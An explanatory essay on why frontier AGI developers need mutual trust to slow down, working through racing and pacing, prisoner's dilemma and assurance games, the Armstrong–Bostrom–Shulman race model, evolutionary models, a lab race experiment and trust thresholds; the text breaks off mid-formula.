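# Why developers of artificial general intelligence need one another's trust to slow down safely

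## Who controls the pace of AGI development, and what would a cautious pace be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and people dispute whether any existing system meets one, but the question of how fast to build more capable systems arises either way. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them.

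Several companies in the United States and China work at or near the frontier of AGI development, so no single company sets the pace. To slow development, they would have to agree to do so, and each would have to believe that the others were keeping the agreement. Companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies.

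Much of the theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, because the stakes of a race are clearest there. The difference between superintelligence and AGI matters a little. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might profit from spreading AGI through its economy, whether or not it developed AGI first. That would make winning the race to AGI worth less.

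### Racing, pacing and four ways to slow down

Racing means developing AGI as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work, while pacing means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work and institutions can keep up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives "pace" and "cautious" exact meanings. In its model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. The frontier, A, is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold, X, represents the state of institutions and of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While the distance D = A − X is above zero, both firms risk a disaster that would end the profits of both. At zero or below there is no risk, so the fastest safe course is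 to advance along the threshold at speed g. A firm that has overshot can pause, but the danger persists until safety catches up, which takes D/g units of time. In reality, nobody can measure X directly, and much of the disagreement about pace is over where X stands.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, uses "pacing" more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As he uses it, pacing requires companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they did, but it does not require a halt to training.

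People say "slowing down" of four quite different acts.

Delaying a model's release protects outsiders from misuse, but the developer still has the model and can go on building the next one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

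Developers can slow down at an earlier stage by pausing a training run. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company continued smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

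A limit on the rate of progress allows training to continue, but more slowly. One possible limit is a waiting period. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Another possible limit is a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable.

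Stopping means that nobody trains more capable systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two such demands by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. In an open letter in March 2023, the institute asked for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In a statement in October 2025, it asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slower pace but rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable.

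### Where speed and safety conflict

Careful development takes time and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the costs of data curation, testing, research into social effects, and technical work to make a system reliable, as well as the revenue lost when a careful company declines to build a product. If being first is worth a lot, the delay may cost more than all of these.

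The conflict is sharper because the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research. Gan (2026) builds a model on this constraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, a developer at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, leaving 45 percent for customers. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

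Using more chips for safety would help only to a limited extent, because half of the safety learning in the model's baseline depends on elapsed time alone. If every developer raised the share of its chips used for safety to 25 percent and kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule that slowed all of them would lower it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range, so the difference between the two policies deserves more weight than the exact probabilities.

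A slower pace is not necessarily safer. In Gan's model, an extra month lets safety knowledge build up before stronger systems arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use. If all the danger came from that exposure, at a constant rate, slowing down would raise the total risk. The case for delay depends on danger growing with capability or coming from rapid jumps, and on someone using the time to add to safety knowledge.

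In some places speed and safety do not pull apart at all. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy elsewhere, and its maker may also face lawsuits, tighter regulation and a damaged name. Askell and colleagues think these forces explain why drug companies, who also gain from being early, do not race each other to the bottom. Staff can exert the same sort of pressure. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. (He is describing his own firm's strategy, so some discount is in order.)

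Market pressure leaves two large gaps in safety, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is and have no reason to pay to protect strangers. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its owner. An AI disaster could mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company responsible. Waiting for failures to reduce sales is also a poor plan if one failure could be irreversible.

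### How slow is cautious?

Gan's answer is a takeoff of 69 months under the common rule, against 18 months for three racing developers. The 18 months are again an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the rule serves only the developers' joint interest, leaving out everybody else's losses. Still, the arithmetic is instructive. With Gan's numbers, a takeoff of T months at a research share of x percent satisfies

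2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing and progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research. For the takeoff to last 69 months, the research share has to fall to about 0.06 percent. Capabilities would then grow at first at roughly one thirtieth of racing speed, which most people would struggle to distinguish from a stop.

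Those who want a slowdown disagree about how much extra time it needs to provide. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argues that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, that getting the risk very low will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time gained to try to negotiate an international deal. The disagreement depends on how hard alignment is, which no experiment has settled. The length of the slowdown affects who has to take part, because one country's lead might be long enough to allow a one-year delay but would not allow a delay of many years.

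### Who sets the pace in late 2026

The US developers that matter most are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), Amodei says the US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up a sizeable part of such a lead.

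Chinese developers limit how far American developers can slow down without losing their place. Opponents of a one-sided halt often cite Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment shortly after the 2025 call for a ban.

The American and Chinese governments could bind their own companies, but Washington has so far done little to limit how fast its companies develop AGI. On September 29, 2026, the five developers and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Washington also controls exports of advanced chips to China. It could also allow American companies to coordinate on pace, since some kinds of agreement are legally difficult without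 government support. Any pace that covered both countries would need Beijing's consent.

Suppliers of chips and capital also influence the pace. A developer cannot race for long without new data centres, and impatient shareholders may make it hard to slow down. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 and raised 81.3 billion dollars, according to UA.News. In its filing of October 26, the company had already told investors that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month, and warned them that safety measures might slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when Amodei's essay put the delay in the headlines on November 30, techtrenches.dev reports. The rise is poor evidence of what investors think of caution, because they had been able to read about the delay for five weeks and a stock index was adding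 the company that same day.

### Two games

Game theory describes situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices that is stable because no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It may not be good for anyone.

Take two developers, A and B, each of which either holds back or races. The numbers are payoffs, A's first, and higher is better. With the following payoffs the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma:

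| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because either one can still get 5 by breaking it while the other keeps it.

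Now lower the payoff of racing against a restrained rival from 5 to 3 and leave everything else alone. The result is an assurance game, which some authors call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but should still race if B races. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and A's choice depends on what it believes B will do. Each developer is afraid of being the only one to slow down, but neither wants to take advantage of the other.

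Whether the true figure is closer to 5 or 3 depends on how much of the danger falls on the racer. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is an assurance game, in which winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint. They reason that an AI strong enough to overpower a rival's military would also threaten the state that built it if control failed, and that trying to build it could provoke a war. Roussel and colleagues show that a single model of two states can produce both games, depending on how heavily the states weigh a loss of control against the benefits of winning. They think the room for a mutual halt is limited now but growing.

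It is also possible that neither table applies. A prisoner's dilemma requires both parties to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) spells out this condition for its own laboratory game. In a single round of that game, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so both would prefer to race. The game becomes a dilemma only once the maximum accumulated risk to a player exceeds about 13 percent. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are small will likewise see nothing wrong with the real race.

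### Many projects, one project, or one project with several owners

AGI development is currently decentralised, so each project decides its own pace. The projects' separate decisions determine which cell of the table is the outcome.

A centralised project puts development under one authority. If that authority controlled both A and B, it could pick the cell with 4 and 4 in either game, without having to guess at anyone's intentions. However, such proposals tend to leave out rival countries. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and that programme would still have a Chinese rival. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs reduced racing among Western companies against the concentration of power, and finds it very unclear which matters more.

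In a joint project, several companies or states control the work together, and some writers have proposed a single international one. A joint project's pace depends on its rules for consent. One cautious member can hold the project back if every member must agree to speed up, and one impatient member can keep it at full speed if every member must agree to slow down. A member that suspects another of running a second project at home again faces the situation in one of the two tables.

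## Why does a developer that sees its rivals moving fast have little reason to slow down?

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a developer whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The 0 is an assumption, and whether a real developer would do that badly by slowing down alone depends on facts about AI development. Many people inside the frontier companies expect that it would, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called their situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury makes a similar argument about countries, that America can't pause because China won't.

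### What a lone slowdown buys and what it costs

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models get stronger, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since the argument was its main justification for rewriting an earlier promise to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

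The effect of a slowdown on the danger depends partly on who slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger stays the same if the firm in second place slows down, because the frontier advances as before. If the leader slows down, the frontier advances more slowly only until the next firm catches up, so the world gains at most as much time as the leader was ahead, which is a few months among the US companies.

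Some dangers add up across developers, so one developer can reduce the total risk by slowing down alone. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41 percent. If one developer stops completely, the chance falls to 34 percent. That is a large reduction, but the developer that stops bears the whole burden of stopping, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the developer that stops was unusually careful and had only a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total falls by little more than one percentage point. The most careful company is therefore the one that reduces the risk least by stopping, even though it is also the most likely to consider it.

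The losses from slowing down are harder to measure. Customers can move to a stronger model, and a company with less revenue can buy fewer chips for its next model and for safety research. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave. Governments listen more to companies at the frontier than to those that have fallen behind. These losses grow with the length of the slowdown, and a delay of a few weeks may cause hardly any of them. The closest thing to a measurement is Amodei's own estimate of the lead Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos.

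The risk of losing staff is probably the weakest of these reasons not to slow down. If Amodei is right that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, a slowdown might attract as many people as it drives away.

Losing influence is a more serious concern, but it is also easier to abuse as a reason not to slow down. A developer may sincerely believe that AGI will go better if the developer stays ahead of its rivals, and it may be right. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, they all race, even though at most one of them can be the most careful. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because a developer can use it to excuse each cut in safety that staying ahead seems to require.

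A company that waits alone until its safeguards are ready could also end up waiting forever. Anthropic came to think that some of the safeguards it had planned for later stages, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve.

One objection to this argument is that a leader's slowdown can also slow its followers. Followers learn from the leader's products, their investors compare them with the leader, and they have less reason to fear being left behind when nobody is pulling ahead. But a leader that slows down is also easier to overtake, which gives followers more reason to put in extra effort. Reasoning alone does not settle which effect is larger, so the objection needs to be tested.

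The other reply is that the slower developer can win customers with a safer product. A good reputation with customers is valuable if most of the reward comes from selling products year after year, but much less so if most of it comes from reaching AGI first.

### A model in which the winner's caution decides the outcome

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the race with simple mathematics in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team in proportion to the level of safety it chooses, so lowering safety by 0.2 helps it as much as being 0.2 more capable would.

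The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.4 it considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad.

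A team can have a high e because it expects its rivals to misuse AGI or because it just wants the money. In the model, the team has the same incentive to cut safety in either case.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, provided that it still wins. How safe can it afford to be? Say it chooses safety s. The second team has two options:

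- It can stay behind. The leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, so the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
- It can cut its own safety until it overtakes. As it starts D behind, it needs a safety level just below s − D. Its expected payoff is then just below s − D.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and win.

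If the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and enmity is e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.4, it chooses 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 percent. When the lead is zero, the winner takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero. A lead as large as e is enough for complete safety.

With the same numbers, D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, suppose the leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6. The second team would get 0.36 by staying behind, but it can get almost 0.4 by cutting its safety to just below 0.4 and winning, so it does. The chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to slightly over 60 percent, and the original leader's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.24. This illustrates Anthropic's argument that extra caution by one developer lets a less careful one win. But the argument applies only above 0.5. Up to that point the leader loses nothing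 by being careful, so in this model a developer with a lead has no excuse for using none of it on safety.

Anything that makes losing less painful also makes the leader safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by every firm to give part of the profits to good causes if it wins. If the firms pledge half, and if they value those causes no more than a rival's victory, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the firms have to trust the winner to pay, and after winning it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

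### More teams, and more knowledge of where everyone stands

In the full model, each team's capability is a random draw from 0 to some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill and resources matter a lot compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

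| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When two teams at maximum enmity go from complete ignorance to complete knowledge, the danger rises from zero to 42 percent, although most people would expect information to reduce it.

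A team that knows nobody's capability, its own included, doesn't know whether the race is close. Suppose it lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. The two balance at

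s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The formula also explains why extra competitors are dangerous. With five teams, each one expects to lose four times out of five, so most of the time its own recklessness would have no consequences. The benefit of cutting a corner stays the same.

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. When the two are nearly level, they abandon almost all their precautions. Close finishes are more common with more teams. At µ = 2, the average gap between first and second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

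When teams know only their own capability, a weak team cuts its safety heavily because it has little other chance of winning, while a strong team can take more care. A very unsafe team therefore wins only if every team is weak. As a result, adding competitors can reduce the danger, although it usually increases it. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because at least one of the five is probably strong.

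Another exception occurs when capability differences and enmity are both small. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the danger is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. The danger is still lowest, at zero, when neither team knows even its own capability.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder, which means developers should not necessarily hide their progress. Complete ignorance may also no longer be possible. When they wrote in 2013, nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. Frontier developers now publish test scores with their new models, which puts them much closer to the bottom row of the table.

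Two of the model's simplifications probably make the race look more desperate than it is. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a leader can't slow down for a month, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. In later models with repeated choices, restraint can sustain itself under some conditions. The original model also has exactly one winner, whereas in reality the second-best AI company still has customers.

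Other assumptions in the model make the situation look better than it is. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, although a careless developer in third place may be dangerous too. All the teams also feel the same enmity towards each other, whereas an American company might mind losing to a Chinese one far more than losing to its neighbour in San Francisco. Enmity never exceeds 1, which excludes any team that would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. No one knows how to convert a lead of four months into a value of D. The formula D/e is useful for seeing the direction of an effect, but I would not trust anybody who applied it to real companies.

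### When unsafe behaviour spreads although safety would be better for all

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams calculate their best strategy, whereas in evolutionary models developers only have to copy whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and race each other over many rounds. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability p. In every round, the two share the revenue from their products so far in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie.

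Consider a short race, in which the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. If both developers are unsafe they finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They are better off being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or in other words if

p > 1 − 1/s.

For safe behaviour to spread by imitation, the risk has to be higher than that:

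p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and leaves the developers better off. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without any help. Between the two, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would do better if all developers were safe.

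The model's example, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, illustrates the middle zone. If the risk is 60 percent and we ignore the small product revenue, two safe developers earn 50 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe developer earns 60 and the safe one nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70 percent, the unsafe developer in a mixed pair earns only 45, less than the 50 it would earn by also being safe, so the game becomes an assurance game. Unsafe behaviour still spreads, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one still earns nothing, and in a population with plenty of both, that loss outweighs the modest advantage of mutual safety. How likely a rival is to hold back therefore matters a great deal, even when no developer wants to exploit another.

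In a short race, adding more developers widens the zone of conflict, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Adding developers that play tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying their rival's last move, does not help either. Tit-for-tat protects cooperation in many repeated games, but here the unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead, so retaliation comes too late to stop it from winning the prize.

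The model can also be used to test the reply about customers. Outsiders have some chance in each round of discovering the unsafe developer's conduct. If they do, nobody buys its product that round and a safe rival gets all the revenue. With the model's standard values, and leaving aside the risk of disaster, the safe developer earns more from products than its unsafe rival when the chance of exposure is above 37.5 percent per round. In a very long race, this is enough to make safe behaviour common. In the short race it makes little difference, because the safe developer gains only a few units of revenue while its rival wins a prize worth 150 per round.

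A safer product gives developers a good reason to be careful while AGI is far away, but a poor one when they believe it is close. The result for the short race stays the same even if an unsafe developer that is exposed also loses its revenue in all later rounds. In the model, however, exposure never makes a developer lose the prize itself. A government that could halt an unsafe project would change developers' incentives far more than disappointed customers do.

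A safe developer may also have ways to slow its rivals, such as reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers sanction an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. If the sanction is heavy enough to stop both developers, and the prize is large, safe behaviour spreads throughout the zone where it previously failed. For this to happen, the safe developer has to be able to slow its rival as well as itself.

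A few influential companies might be able to set an example. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this by modelling developers in networks. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour is much rarer than when everyone interacts with everyone, in both short and long races. Giving every developer the same number of connections makes little difference. The frontier looks more like this second case, with a handful of companies that all compete with each other. Smaller developers further from the frontier may be easier to lead by example.

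All of these models describe large populations in which strategies spread over many races, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they may race to AGI only once. The thresholds of 33 and 78 percent follow from the models' assumptions and are not estimates of how risky real AI development is.

### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people in a race respond to their rivals in these ways. They recruited paid participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each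 round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

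Suppose players had to choose one action for the whole race. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two safe players could expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players 27 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player could expect 5 points and the unsafe player about 49. This is an assurance game because each player does best by matching the other, getting 59 rather than 49 against a safe player and 27 rather than 5 against an unsafe one. The game is also an assurance game at 90 percent. At 10 percent, a player can expect more points from playing unsafe whatever the other player does.

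Trusting players fared worse in the real game because players could change their choice between rounds. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, doing this carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Always playing Safe is therefore not part of any equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han found, at any of the three risk levels.

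The hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance failed. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, at 64 percent.

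What they found instead came from exploratory analysis, meaning that they looked for patterns after seeing the data. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest version is about 0.61, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, that means a rise to about 65 percent. (Strictly, the figure applies to players who had themselves just played Safe and were in an average position in the race.)

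Being behind also seemed to make players more likely to choose Unsafe. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is fragile. It is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). The pattern also disappears among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The finding about rivals is more robust, but the effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand.

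If the patterns are real, a lone slowdown has two opposing effects. A developer that holds back makes its rival somewhat more likely to hold back in the next round, which is the closest thing to evidence that a leader's restraint can slow its followers. But the developer that slows down also loses ground, and players who had lost ground were more tempted by Unsafe. A leader with some distance to spare is better placed to try this than a developer that is already behind.

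The experiment can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. Each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, so the researchers describe their results as associations. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't compare them with people developing the same technology without competition. Unlike laboratories, the participants had two minutes for each decision, a few pounds at stake, no colleagues, investors or regulators to answer to, and no way to talk to the other player.

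The most important difference between the experiment and the race to AGI is who bears the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so a player could avoid the danger entirely by playing Safe and accepting defeat. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, letting an unsafe rival win was the better choice, because a player who stayed half a step behind never faced a setback. But a company that drops out of the real race will still be among the victims if the winner's system causes a catastrophe.

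## How much trust does a shared slowdown need, and must every party join?

A developer that won't slow down alone may be willing to slow down if others do too. Its decision then depends on how confident it is that they will.

### The trust threshold

Let R be a developer's payoff if it and its rival both hold back, T its payoff if it races against a restrained rival, P its payoff if both race, and S its payoff if it slows down alone. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff.) If developer A thinks that developer B will hold back with probability p, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S from holding back and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing if

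p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what A gains by matching a restrained rival instead of exploiting it, and the right side is what A loses by being the only one to slow down, each weighted by its probability. Provided R is greater than T, this becomes

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The fraction, called the trust threshold, is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, in the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If A thinks B is 60 percent likely to hold back, A races, because it expects a payoff of 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back. At 70 percent, A holds back, because it expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing.

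In the prisoner's dilemma T is 5, so R − T is negative and no value of p satisfies the inequality. If the game is played once, no amount of trust is enough.

B has a threshold too, so A must also guess how much B trusts A. Suppose A has no idea, and thinks B's trust is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. B holds back only if its trust is above two thirds, and A puts the chance of that at one third. This is below A's own threshold of two thirds, so A races, and B can reason the same way. Developers who know this little about each other's beliefs will hold back only if the threshold is one half or less.

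In the evolutionary model of Han, Pereira and colleagues, safe behaviour spread without help only when the risk of disaster was above 78 percent. This is because the trust threshold in their short race falls to exactly one half at that risk. When the risk is 70 percent, the threshold is still 82 percent.

### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help AI companies cooperate on responsible development. Four of them each change a payoff, and therefore the threshold of trust a developer needs to slow down. The fifth, high trust, brings the developer closer to that threshold without changing it.

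| Factor | Term it moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A company shows rivals what it is doing about safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | S rises | Customers stay with a careful company that has fallen behind |
| Low advantage | T falls | A regulator penalises a company that cuts corners to get ahead |
| Shared downside | P falls | Companies that all cut corners face lawsuits |

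Moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. But in the prisoner's dilemma, lowering P from 2 to 1 achieves nothing, because racing against a restrained rival still yields 5, which is more than R. Creating a threshold requires raising R or lowering T until R exceeds T.

Most practical measures change two payoffs at once. A fine for racing lowers both T and P, because the racer pays it whatever its rival does. In the assurance game, a fine of one point cuts the threshold from two thirds to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1.5 points creates a threshold of one half, and a fine of more than 2 points makes holding back the best choice even for a developer that trusts nobody. This is a strong argument for regulation, as long as the regulator can tell who is racing and the fine is large compared with the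 prize.

Trust also depends on what each company thinks the other believes. A company that underestimates the danger sees more to gain from racing against a restrained rival. Its more careful rival knows this and trusts it less, even if the company has never broken a promise. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to correct each other's mistakes about the risks. They also point out that when one company visibly trusts another, it gives the other a reason to trust it in return, and that visible distrust has the opposite effect.

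A developer can try to increase its rivals' trust by making a promise. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A rival in the lead that believed this could be more careful. However, OpenAI would judge whether the leader's values and safety were good enough, which gives it wide discretion to keep racing.

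### Is racing the best choice whatever rivals do?

The threshold is irrelevant to anyone who thinks T exceeds R, as many advocates of racing do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for racing to four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a country's security therefore depends on who controls it first, and some rival is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country wins everything if it alone races and loses everything if only its rival does.

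In a tweet, Hunter Ash compares superintelligence to nuclear missiles already in the air. Ash argues that once another country has superintelligence, a country that has not built its own cannot retaliate and so loses. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, sets out to rebut this argument.

This is a claim about S, the payoff of slowing down alone. The post shows that S has no bearing on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Let winning be worth W, let a disaster be as bad as −D, and let q be the probability that a newly built superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. A country that races against a restrained rival can expect

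T = (1 − q)W − qD,

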